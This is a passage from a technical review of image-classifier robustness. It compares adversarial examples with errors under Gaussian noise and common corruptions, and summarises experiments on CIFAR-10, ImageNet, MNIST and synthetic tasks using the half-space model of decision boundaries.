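The theorems also show how such a classifier can be accurate. Suppose two classes fill balls of radius 1 whose centres are only 0.1 apart, and a plane halfway between the centres separates them. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to the slice through its centre parallel to this plane, so nearly all points fall on the correct side. At ImageNet's dimension, the theorems imply that the classifier makes practically no mistakes, even though more than 99.9% of points are within 0.06 of the boundary. They also imply that random changes of up to 2.5 cause an error at most about twice in ten million tries.

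This depends on the margin of 0.05 between each centre and the plane. Random noise of length $r$ moves a point only about $r/\sqrt{n}$ towards the boundary, which in high dimensions is far less than 0.05. Sutton and colleagues then remove the gap by considering two half-balls that touch along their flat faces. As the number of dimensions grows, the typical distance from a point to the boundary now shrinks at the same rate as the movement caused by noise, so random changes keep producing errors at a steady rate. The gap in the first case therefore prevents random testing from revealing the weakness, even though a gap between the data and the boundary is normally good.

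From these results Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples, and that methods which certify robustness by adding noise would need exponentially many samples. At first sight this contradicts both the 2019 argument and randomised smoothing. The difference lies in what stays fixed as the dimension grows. Sutton and colleagues fix the total length of the noise. Gaussian noise with a fixed $\sigma$ has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which grows with the dimension, as they acknowledge. Putting $r = \sigma\sqrt{n}$ into their bound gives, for large $n$,

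$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{n\sigma^2}\right)^{n/2} \approx \; \frac{1}{2}\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

and the dimension has dropped out. With $d = 0.23$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the bound is about 3%, and the exact error rate is 1%. A few hundred noisy copies would be enough to reveal it. Smoothing escapes the objection for a related reason: it certifies the majority vote, so it does not have to find rare errors, and 100,000 samples can certify a radius of up to $3.8\sigma$ in any dimension.

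Whether noise can expose a nearby boundary therefore depends on how strong the noise is. If the boundary is flat, 2,000 random samples have an even chance of including at least one error once the noise is about 16 times as long as the distance to the boundary on CIFAR-10, or 114 times on ImageNet. Sutton and colleagues also used 2,000 samples per image, but their noise was at most 10 times the size of the smallest successful attack. They found that attack by changing each image along the direction of the loss gradient. For CIFAR-10 they trained a small network on each pair of classes, and for ImageNet they used two ready-made networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

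| Test images | Open to the attack (%) | Of these, mislabelled after a random change up to 5 times as large (%) | Up to 10 times as large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes (median) | 89.96 | 2.57 | 40.57 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2 | not measured | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.07 | not measured | 1.4 |

An image counts as mislabelled here if even one of the 2,000 random changes fooled the network, so the networks were far more stable under random changes than under chosen ones. But they were less stable than the theorem guarantees for a flat boundary at the measured distance. On CIFAR-10 at 10 times the attack size, the theorem's upper limit is about 2 mislabelled images in 10,000, but the networks mislabelled 4 in 10. The boundaries may curve towards the images, or the attack, which searched along a single direction, may have overestimated the distance. If the nearest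 errors were at a little over 60% of the measured distance, a flat boundary would produce errors on about 40% of the images. Telling these explanations apart requires a stronger search for nearby errors.

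## Measurements of noise errors and boundary distance in trained networks

Ford and colleagues searched for nearby errors with PGD, which, unlike the single-direction attack of Sutton and colleagues, can follow a curved boundary. They tested whether the nearest errors are about as far away as they would be if the boundary were flat, given how often the network errs in noise.

### Noise level against the nearest error

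For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level $\sigma$ at which a network mislabels 1% of noisy copies. The linear formula then puts the nearest error at a distance of $2.33\sigma$. They compared this prediction with the L2 distance to the nearest error that PGD could find.

They did this for five networks. Three were trained on CIFAR-10: one with ordinary training, one with Gaussian augmentation (up to $\sigma = 0.4$), and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The other two were trained on ImageNet, one with ordinary training and one with Gaussian augmentation. No ImageNet network with substantial adversarial robustness was publicly available at the time.

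Ford and colleagues plotted the median of each group of 50 images, and most groups lay close to the line. The adversarially trained network deviated from it the most, towards larger distances. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both increased the tolerable noise level and the distance to the boundary, but augmentation had more effect on the noise level and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are not surprisingly close, given how these networks perform in noise, and that the boundary needs no strange properties to explain them.

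A point below the line means the boundary is closer than a flat one would be, but a point above it is ambiguous, because the boundary may bend away from the image or PGD may have missed a closer error. So for most groups, the nearest error is no further away than the formula implies, but it could be nearer. Medians of 50 images also hide individual images far from the line.

The search also covered only distances up to 1. A flat boundary at that distance corresponds to $\sigma = 0.43$, so an image that tolerates more noise could not appear on the line. This limit may have hidden part of the adversarially trained network's departure from the line.

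The comparison only works image by image, because very different distributions of errors can have the same average. An average error rate of 1% could mean that every image has a 1% error rate, or that the network always mislabels one image in a hundred and never mislabels the rest. Ford and colleagues measured how error rates varied across test images for a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained and tested with noise of $\sigma = 0.1$. About 40% of the images had an error rate of at least 0.1%, so the errors were not confined to a few difficult images. For a flat boundary, an error rate of at least 0.1% means that there is an error within a distance of 0.31 from the image.

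### Slices through single images

Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through image space. A typical slice passes through a clean image, an error found with random noise and an error found by PGD. They coloured each point by the label the network assigns to it.

One slice starts from an ImageNet photograph of a panda. When noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ was added, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that error rate, the half-space model predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph. A targeted attack, which searches for one particular wrong label, found one at 0.189. The prediction was 30% too large, a fairly small discrepancy given that the noisy copies were about 31 away from the photograph.

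An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, found a much closer error. At a distance of 0.024, the network labelled the panda an indri, a kind of lemur. If the indri boundary were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would get that label, but Ford and colleagues do not report how many did. The network may fail very often on noisy copies of this photograph, or the indri region may be shaped so that random noise seldom reaches it. The poodle rate was a reasonable guide to the distance of the nearest poodle error, but a poor one for errors of any kind.

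The prediction was closer for a CIFAR-10 image and a network with ordinary training. At $\sigma = 0.05$ the error rate was about 1.7%, which gives a predicted distance of 0.106, and PGD found an error at 0.12. Ford and colleagues then averaged many of the noisy copies that the network had mislabelled. The network also mislabelled the average, even though it was only 0.33 from the clean image, compared with 2.8 for a typical noisy copy. Errors that filled a half-space would give this result, since the average of any points on one side of a plane is on the same side. If the errors had been in small pockets scattered in all directions, their average would probably have been among correctly labelled points near the clean image.

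Other slices were more complicated. In one, the PGD error and the random error had different wrong labels, so a single plane could not account for both.

### Noisy images and the isoperimetric limit

For any classifier, the isoperimetric inequality limits how far noisy images can be from an error. Ford and colleagues measured how close real networks come to this limit. For each test image, they made 1,000 noisy copies, ran 200 steps of PGD from each one and recorded the median distance to an error.

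All five networks were already close to the limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the boundary distances mainly by reducing the error rate in noise, which is the only way a network at the limit can increase them. PGD may overestimate the distances here too, and if so, the networks are further below the limit than they appear.

### Predicting noise errors from the gradient

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, tested flatness without searching for errors. They used the network's gradient to predict how often noise would change its label, then compared the prediction with the actual rate over 10,000 noisy copies of the input.

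A network computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. Let $g(x)$ be the score of the chosen class minus the score of another class, so that the label changes where $g$ reaches zero. If $g$ is roughly linear near $x_0$, it reaches zero at a distance of about $g(x_0)/\|\nabla g(x_0)\|$. With only two classes, the share of noisy copies that keep their label is then

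$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g(x_0)}{\sigma\,\|\nabla g(x_0)\|}\right)$$

which is the linear formula again, with the distance taken from the gradient. With ten classes there are nine planes, and a noisy copy may cross several of them. Han and colleagues use a multivariate normal distribution to avoid counting such copies more than once.

A second version of the estimate averages $g$ and its gradient over about five noisy copies, so that the linear approximation fits the region where the noise lands. For 50 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18, this took six seconds on a GPU, compared with 20 minutes for counting.

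The averaged version was the most accurate, and the version using only the gradient at the clean image was nearly as accurate. Both became less accurate as the noise grew. Han and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on large gradients, which has much the same effect as Gaussian augmentation. With a stronger penalty, the averaged version remained accurate at higher noise levels. However, good results at low noise are weak evidence of flatness, because nearly all noisy copies keep their label there. Even the network's ordinary confidence score, which does not depend on the noise level, was nearly right at low noise.

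A correct prediction of the error rate also does not guarantee a correct distance. Suppose that

$$g(x_0 + \eta) = c - u \cdot \eta - k\|\eta\|^2$$

where $u$ has length 1 and $k$ is a small curvature, equal in all directions. In high dimensions $\|\eta\|^2$ is nearly constant at $n\sigma^2$, so the curved term acts like a fixed subtraction from $c$. The error rate is the same as for a plane at a distance of $c - kn\sigma^2$.

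For example, take a CIFAR-10 image with $c = 0.5$, $k = 0.0088$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. The error rate in noise is about 1%. The linear formula puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23, but the true distance is 0.50 because the curved term is negligible so close to the clean image. The averaged estimate would get the error rate right, while the estimate from the clean image's gradient would predict almost no errors. Han and colleagues found that the two estimates were similarly accurate on their ResNet-18, which suggests the network had little curvature of this kind at the noise levels where both worked. Such curvature is one possible reason why Ford and colleagues found larger distances in the adversarially trained network.

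### A task with a known true boundary

With photographs, nobody can say exactly where one class ends and another begins. For *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) therefore invented a task in which a computer can calculate the correct label. The network sees a 60 by 60 pixel drawing of a single curve and has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A list of 1,200 numbers determines each drawing. By changing these numbers a little at a time and recalculating the label, they could estimate how far a drawing is from the true class boundary.

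A ResNet-34 trained once on each of 66 million drawings, about 55 times the number of images in ImageNet, reached 98.75% accuracy. Its mistakes were mostly on hard cases. About 53% of the mislabelled drawings were within the smallest tested distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all drawings.

Even so, a PGD attack on the pixels with an L2 budget of 0.15, a change that is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. It worked on both easy and hard drawings. An attack on the 1,200 numbers, which can only produce other valid drawings, never reduced accuracy below 94.8%. The network had thus learned from enormous amounts of clean data to label drawings well, but not the slightly altered pixel patterns around them.

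Kindermans and Staats then added Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ during training. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose to 92.84%, and most remaining errors were on drawings close to the true boundary. The half-space model helps explain why noise worked so well here. At this noise level, a flat boundary 0.15 away corresponds to an error rate of 3%, which is a modest target for a network with so much data. A distance of 0.30 would require an error rate below 0.01%.

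The larger boundary distance matters for larger images. A 120 by 120 image has four times as many pixels as a 60 by 60 image, so an attack needs twice the L2 size to change each pixel by the same amount. A network trained with noise at the higher resolution kept 96.50% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.15 but only 88.52% at 0.30. Kindermans and Staats do not expect this defence to scale indefinitely, and they note that Gaussian augmentation had been much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even in the network trained with noise, PGD did far more damage than random noise of the same size.

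### A digit classifier that resists attacks but not noise

Ford and colleagues found one clear exception to the link between noise errors and boundary distance, the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially. It resists small L-infinity perturbations but does worse in Gaussian noise than a normally trained network.

| Test | Ordinary training (% correct) | Adversarial training (% correct) |
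|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.3$ | 96.9 | 78.2 |
| Pepper noise (random black pixels) | 81.4 | 27.5 |
| Gaussian noise limited to the 100 main directions of variation in the data | 63.3 | 47.1 |
| Random warping of the image | 89.5 | 93.2 |

The likely reason is that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. A network can learn to threshold its input, treating every pixel below some value as black and every pixel above it as white. If the threshold is halfway between black and white, an adversary who may change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot push a fully black or white pixel across it. Gaussian noise has no such limit, and at $\sigma = 0.3$ it pushes about 5% of the pixels across, or some 37 of the 784 in a digit.

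The linear formula does not apply to a boundary made by thresholding, because such a boundary is far from flat. Thresholding does not transfer to colour photographs, whose pixel values are spread over the whole range. The case still shows that a network can gain real robustness in one norm without becoming any more robust to noise.

### Corruption accuracy can change on its own

A more recent experiment separates the two kinds of robustness on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) study networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. The features must then share directions, which is called superposition, so a change that strengthens one feature also affects others. Stevinson and colleagues argue that attacks exploit this interference.

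To control the amount of superposition, the researchers inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer, a common type of image network. The layer had between two and ten dimensions for the ten classes. To rule out the possibility that a narrow layer simply makes a network worse at everything, they measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C as well as under a PGD attack with an L-infinity budget of 2/255.

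| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Clean images (% correct) | CIFAR-10-C (% correct) | Under attack (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 |

Corruption accuracy stayed at 85% to 87% of clean accuracy across the four networks, and accuracy under attack hardly changed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is not a general effect of reduced capacity. However, the attack may have been too strong to show differences between the networks, as all four failed on most images. The network with the narrowest layer kept a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack (20%) than the one with the widest layer (15%), so these figures do not support the idea that more superposition means less robustness.

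These results do not contradict the half-space model either. Changing every pixel value by 2/255 moves an image an L2 distance of 0.43. If the boundary were flat and gave equal weight to all pixel values, an image would have to be more than 0.43 from the boundary to survive the attack, and its error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$ would have to be below about seven in a million. Networks that mislabel 23% to 50% of corrupted images probably have far higher error rates than this, although CIFAR-10-C includes many corruptions other than Gaussian noise. Two networks can therefore differ by 27 points in corruption accuracy and have almost the same adversarial accuracy when both are far above the error rates that adversarial robustness requires.

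### Noise as a check on defences

Unlike PGD, a noise test uses no gradients, so a defence cannot pass it by hiding its gradients. JPEG compression of the input, for instance, includes a rounding step whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, which stalls a gradient search such as PGD.

Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences in Gaussian noise. These included JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, removing noise with a second network, and resizing and padding the image at random. None of them improved accuracy in noise, whereas a network trained with Gaussian augmentation did much better. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already shown in 2018 that such defences make errors harder to find without providing real robustness. The defences' inventors could have seen signs of this problem by running a simple noise test.

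The check can be wrong in both directions. It would have wrongly flagged the MNIST network, which does resist the perturbations it was built to resist. It could also pass a defence that improves accuracy in noise but leaves errors close to clean images. A lack of improvement in noise is therefore a good reason to attack a defence harder, preferably with a method that needs no gradients, but a defence that does improve accuracy in noise still needs to be attacked.

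## Experiments that train for one kind of robustness and test the other

If errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples both depend on an image's distance from the decision boundary, training that moves the boundary away should help with both. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C with four wide ResNets. One was trained normally, one was the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and two were trained with Gaussian noise augmentation, with the noise level capped at 0.1 for one and 0.4 for the other.

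| CIFAR-10-C images | Ordinary training (% correct) | Adversarial training (% correct) | Gaussian augmentation up to 0.1 (% correct) | Gaussian augmentation up to 0.4 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 74.7 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 84.6 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 | 82.9 |
| Contrast, all severities | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
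| Contrast, most severe | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 | 18.0 |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 | 24.0 |

Adversarial training raised the average by 4.6 points, although none of the test corruptions is an adversarial perturbation. Light Gaussian augmentation raised it by 4.9 points, and heavy augmentation lowered it by 1.6.

Most of the gain came from the noise corruptions. The average leaves out Gaussian noise but includes shot, impulse and speckle noise. On the other 12 corruptions, the ordinary network averaged 80.7%, the adversarially trained one 81.8% and the one trained with light Gaussian augmentation 79.4%.

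Those small differences combine large gains on some corruptions with large losses on others. Adversarial training raised accuracy on glass blur from 51.1% to 80.2%, but cut it from 85.7% to 55.3% on the most severe contrast setting. Gaussian augmentation lowered accuracy even more on that setting. Fog and low contrast mainly alter the broad pattern of light and dark in an image, which may be why training against fine-grained perturbations makes models worse at handling them. Ford and colleagues took the losses as a reason to test on many corruptions, since tests using only small perturbations or random noise would not have revealed them.

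### From noise training to adversarial robustness

Training on noise also helps against adversarial attacks. Ford and colleagues found that Gaussian augmentation moderately improved accuracy under PGD, though less than adversarial training did. Rusak, Schott and colleagues measured the same effect on ImageNet with three ResNet-50 networks in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020).

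| Training | Clean images (% correct) | L2 attack, budget 0.12 (% correct) | L-infinity attack, budget 0.001 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 75.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Adversarial | 60.5 | 58.1 | 58.5 |

The noise-trained network gained 8 to 10 points of accuracy under attack without losing accuracy on clean images. But the attack budgets were tiny. An L-infinity budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of 1/255, or a sixteenth of the usual ImageNet budget, and even at that budget the noise-trained network failed on most images.

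One obstacle is that networks still make errors on noisy images after training on them. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with $\sigma = 0.15$. It labelled 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Under the half-space model, for an image's nearest error to be 0.5 away, its error rate at this noise level must be about 0.04%. The network's average error rate on noisy test images was 22.5%, more than 500 times higher. The network generalised poorly to new images, which is also a known problem with adversarial training.

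### Adversarial training on ImageNet

When Rusak and colleagues tested adversarially trained ImageNet networks in 2020, they got the opposite result from the one on CIFAR-10-C.

| Network | Training | ImageNet-C (% correct) | Without noise corruptions (% correct) | Fog (% correct) | Contrast (% correct) | Pixelation (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 39.2 | 42.3 | 45.8 | 39.1 | 44.8 |
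| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 29.1 | 32.0 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 53.4 |
| ResNet-152 | Ordinary | 45.0 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| ResNet-152 with a denoising layer | Adversarial | 35.0 | 35.9 | 4.6 | 9.3 | 54.1 |
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 21.1 | 23.9 | 18.1 | 14.7 | 28.2 |
| AlexNet | Universal adversarial | 22.2 | 23.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 42.3 |

Both adversarially trained ResNets lost about ten points. Universal adversarial training, which uses perturbations that each make a network misclassify many images, raised AlexNet's average slightly, but only because it helped on the noise corruptions.

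Fog and contrast account for about half of the total loss in each ResNet. The rest is harder to explain by a shared cause, because the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was also less accurate in Gaussian noise (20.5%, against 29.3% for the ordinary one). But it was a weaker classifier overall, with 60.5% accuracy on clean images. It kept 48% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 52% for the ordinary network. Much of the gap between the two networks on corrupted images therefore matches the gap on clean ones.

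Rusak and colleagues noted that this disagreed with an earlier result in the ImageNet-C paper for adversarial logit pairing, a defence that trains a network to give similar outputs for a clean image and an adversarially perturbed copy. On a smaller version of ImageNet, the defence made the predicted label flip 41% less often as an image changed slightly. This is weak evidence for a link between the two kinds of robustness, because the test measured the stability of labels under mild changes, not accuracy under severe corruption. Other researchers also found that the defence did not make networks more robust to adversaries, so adversarial robustness can hardly have caused the improvement.

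### The role of the perturbation budget

Studies that found no benefit from adversarial training had mostly tested ready-made networks, whose developers had chosen the perturbation budget for adversarial robustness. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) tuned the budget instead. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different budgets and tested each version on CIFAR-10-C.

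With an L-infinity budget of 1/255, adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images from about 74.6% to 82.7%. With the standard budget of 8/255, accuracy was 73.8%, slightly lower than with ordinary training. L2 budgets gave the same pattern:

| L2 budget in training | Average of 15 corruptions (% correct) | Gaussian noise (% correct) | Frost (% correct) | Fog (% correct) | Contrast (% correct) |
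|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 47.1 | 80.6 | 88.5 | 76.4 |
| 0.01 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 72.3 |
| 0.05 | 81.9 | 76.0 | 87.5 | 80.8 | 65.9 |
| 0.1 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 86.9 | 77.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.2 | 82.9 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 71.5 | 59.3 |
| 0.5 | 79.4 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| 1.0 | 73.7 | 78.4 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 44.0 |

The best L2 budget for corruptions was 0.1, a fifth of the usual one. Even training against perturbations of 0.01, which are far too small to see, gained 3.6 points. However, performance on fog and contrast dropped even at 0.01 and kept dropping as the budget grew.

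Kireev and colleagues attribute the peak to the loss of clean accuracy. A larger budget makes a network more robust to adversaries but less accurate on clean images, which eventually lowers its accuracy on corrupted images too. The half-space model suggests why the benefit runs out so early. The most severe Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has a $\sigma$ of about 0.1, and with that much noise an image on the decision boundary is misclassified 50% of the time. Moving the boundary 0.1 away cuts this to 16%, and 0.2 away cuts it to 2.3%. Moving it further prevents few additional errors on noisy images, while clean accuracy continues to fall.

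A network can therefore become robust to corruptions far larger than its training budget. Most corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C are between 1 and 13 away from the originals in L2 distance, which is 10 to 130 times the best budget. Robustness to adversarial examples, by contrast, does not extend much beyond the training budget.

Choosing a budget by its results on the test corruptions can make the method look better than it is. Kireev and colleagues therefore repeated the choice using only the four spare corruptions. For L2 training, they chose the same budgets. For L-infinity training, the best budget changed on one of the two datasets, but the test accuracy stayed the same. Training with small budgets also takes little compute, because a single gradient step finds a good enough perturbation. With one step, adversarial training took 1.3 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.8 hours for ordinary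 training.

On larger images the gain was much smaller. Kireev and colleagues used ImageNet-100, which has every tenth class of ImageNet at the usual resolution, because tuning on the full dataset would have taken too much computation. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% with ordinary training to 47.7% with the best L-infinity budget and 48.4% with the best L2 budget. They do not explain the difference from CIFAR-10, but stronger noise may be part of it. The Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C goes up to $\sigma = 0.38$, and at that level a flat boundary 0.1 away still gives an error rate of 40%. A larger budget would help more with such noise, but it would also reduce clean accuracy further.

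The perturbation budget therefore explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. The ImageNet networks that did worse were trained for adversarial robustness, and a carefully chosen small budget turned the loss into a slight gain. But at the same budget of 8/255, the network of Mądry and colleagues gained 4.6 points on CIFAR-10-C while the ResNet-18 lost about a point. Kireev and colleagues attribute this difference to the architectures and training settings, and the two averages also cover slightly different corruptions.

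### When gains and losses cancel

Some researchers had concluded from averages like these that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet pictures into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They tested the networks on ten common perturbations, including rotation, translation and partial covering of the image, which ImageNet-C lacks. They scored robustness to each perturbation as accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the clean ones.

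The ordinary network and three of the four adversarially trained ones each had an average score of 0.85, and the fourth had 0.84. But the scores for individual perturbations changed a great deal. In the network trained with PGD, the score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 for Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 for blur. It fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for contrast, from 0.94 to 0.87 for brightness and from 0.89 to 0.81 for translation. Adversarial training clearly affected robustness to common perturbations, but the gains and losses cancelled out in the average.

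Whether the gains and losses cancel depends on which perturbations go into the average. Laugros and colleagues included only one type of noise and one type of blur, because training on one type had also protected networks from the others. ImageNet-C has three types of noise and four of blur, and the same networks would probably have shown a gain with those proportions. The training budget also varied at random between about 1/255 and 13/255, so most of the training perturbations were larger than the budget that later worked best on CIFAR-10-C.

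They also ran the reverse experiment, training a network on all ten perturbations at once. Its average score rose to 0.97, but its score under a PGD attack only rose from 0.00 to 0.01. The attacks went up to 13/255, which was too large to reveal a small improvement in boundary distance. Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50 gained ten points under an L-infinity attack because that attack was limited to far smaller pixel changes.

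### Overfitting to one noise level

On CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training with a small budget did better than Gaussian augmentation of every training image (83.4% against 80.5%). This is odd, because Gaussian noise is itself one of the test corruptions. The explanation lies in which perturbations each method covers. Since Gaussian noise nearly always has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, Gaussian augmentation amounts to minimising

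$$\mathbb{E}_{\|\delta\|_2 = \sigma\sqrt{n}}\,[\,L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\,]$$

This is an average over the surface of a sphere around the image. For CIFAR-10 and $\sigma = 0.05$, the sphere has a radius of 2.77. The formula does not require the network to do well inside the sphere, which contains the clean image and images with weaker noise. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst point anywhere in a small ball around the image, so it covers the inside of the ball as well as its surface.

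Kireev and colleagues checked this by measuring the loss on 1,000 test images at different noise levels. For the network trained only on noise with $\sigma = 0.05$, the loss was lowest near that level and higher for both weaker and stronger noise. The network had adapted to the strength of the noise as well as its type. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks did not show this dip.

The remedy is to leave half the images in every batch clean. With the best noise level for each method, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, and clean accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2%. Some of the biggest improvements were on blur, with accuracy on motion blur rising from 72.0% to 82.2%. This makes sense because a network trained only on noisy images is poorly prepared for blurred ones, which have no added noise. The best noise level also doubled, from 0.05 to 0.1, when half the images were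 clean.

The problem was worse on ImageNet-100. Augmenting every image gave 46.7% accuracy on corrupted images, lower than ordinary training, even though the best noise level was only 0.001. Augmenting half of them gave 55.2%, well above adversarial training, but clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 83.8%. Some overfitting also remained, with the loss about 1.6 times as high at $\sigma = 0.2$ as at 0.45.

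Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training did not require half the training images to be clean. Replacing a quarter of the adversarial images with clean ones gave about the same result, and replacing more made it slightly worse.

This also helps explain why researchers disagreed about Gaussian augmentation. Ford and colleagues added noise of varying strength to every image, a compromise between the two schemes. Their Inception v3 network improved from 38.8% to 42.7% on the published ImageNet-C files. Rusak and colleagues started from a trained network of the same type, used clean images for half of each batch and tuned the noise level. Their network improved from 41.6% to 50.2%.

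For ResNet-50, Rusak and colleagues found that a single strong noise level of 0.5 worked best. Training with it raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%, and on the corruptions other than noise from 42.3% to 47.1%. Drawing the noise level from a set between 0.08 and 0.38 gave 45.2% on these other corruptions. The strength of the noise mattered more than its variety, as long as the network was also trained on clean images.

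### Letting an adversary choose the noise

Adversarial noise training, which Rusak and colleagues introduced, is a compromise between Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training. The adversary chooses a noise distribution, then has to draw its perturbations from it at random. If $p_\phi$ is the distribution produced by a small generator network with parameters $\phi$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\, \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p_\phi}\,[\,L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\,]$$

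where every perturbation has the same fixed L2 length. The generator turns Gaussian noise into some other kind of noise. In the basic version it handles each pixel separately, so it can't draw patterns across the image. A second version lets it correlate pixels within 3 by 3 blocks, which can produce something like snow.

Rusak and colleagues trained the generator and the classifier in turn. Half of each batch was clean, 30% had noise from the current generator, and 20% had noise from earlier ones so that the classifier wouldn't lose its robustness to that noise. They also restarted the generator from scratch at regular intervals because it could get stuck on a single kind of noise.

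An adversary can do some damage by choosing the noise distribution, but far more by choosing the perturbation for each image. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the median length of noise that caused an error was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 16.2 for noise from a trained generator. An attack tailored to each image needed a length of only 0.12 to make the network misclassify 45% of the images it had labelled correctly.

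| Training | Gaussian noise needed for an error (median length) | Generated noise needed for an error (median length) | ImageNet-C (% correct) | Without noise corruptions (% correct) | L-infinity attack, budget 0.001 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 15.7 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 18.1 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 74.8 | 31.8 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 28.1 |
| Adversarial noise | 136.7 | 95.4 | 51.1 | 47.7 | 28.6 |

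(The ordinary network's figure for generated noise is 15.7 here because it is an average over four new generators.)

Training on adversarial noise nearly doubled the amount of Gaussian noise the network could tolerate compared with training on Gaussian noise, but it hardly improved accuracy against small adversarial perturbations or on corruptions other than noise. If the decision boundary were flat, its distance from the image would have grown in proportion to the tolerable noise, and accuracy under attack should have risen noticeably.

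### Augmentation aimed at corruptions

Adversarial training can improve corruption robustness, but methods designed for corruptions do better. AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, passes an image through several random chains of simple operations and blends the results. An optional consistency loss penalises the network if its outputs differ between the original image and the altered versions. AugMix leaves out operations that would overlap with the test corruptions, such as changes of contrast and brightness. Rusak and colleagues point out that one operation it keeps, reducing the number of colour levels, still looks a little like JPEG compression, one of the test corruptions.

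Kireev and colleagues retrained AugMix and several other methods on the same ResNet-18:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean (% correct) | CIFAR-10-C (% correct) | ImageNet-100, clean (% correct) | ImageNet-100, corrupted (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
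| Adversarial, inner layers | 93.1 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 48.8 |
| AugMix | 95.0 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 52.3 |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 95.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 59.3 |
| AugMix with consistency loss, and adversarial on inner layers | 94.8 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 61.1 |

AugMix with the consistency loss gained 14 points on CIFAR-10-C and 12 on ImageNet-100, with no loss of clean accuracy. L2 adversarial training gained 9 points on CIFAR-10-C but only 1 on the larger images of ImageNet-100. Its advantage is that it uses no knowledge of what the corruptions look like, except in the choice of perturbation budget.

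The combination in the last row uses a variant of adversarial training that Kireev and colleagues developed. It builds on LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look by comparing a neural network's internal responses to them. Training against every perturbation within a given LPIPS distance is slow because each set of internal responses has to come from an actual picture. Kireev and colleagues dropped this requirement and let the adversary change the responses at several layers directly, within a limit for each layer. One gradient step is then enough, and training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for an earlier perceptual method.

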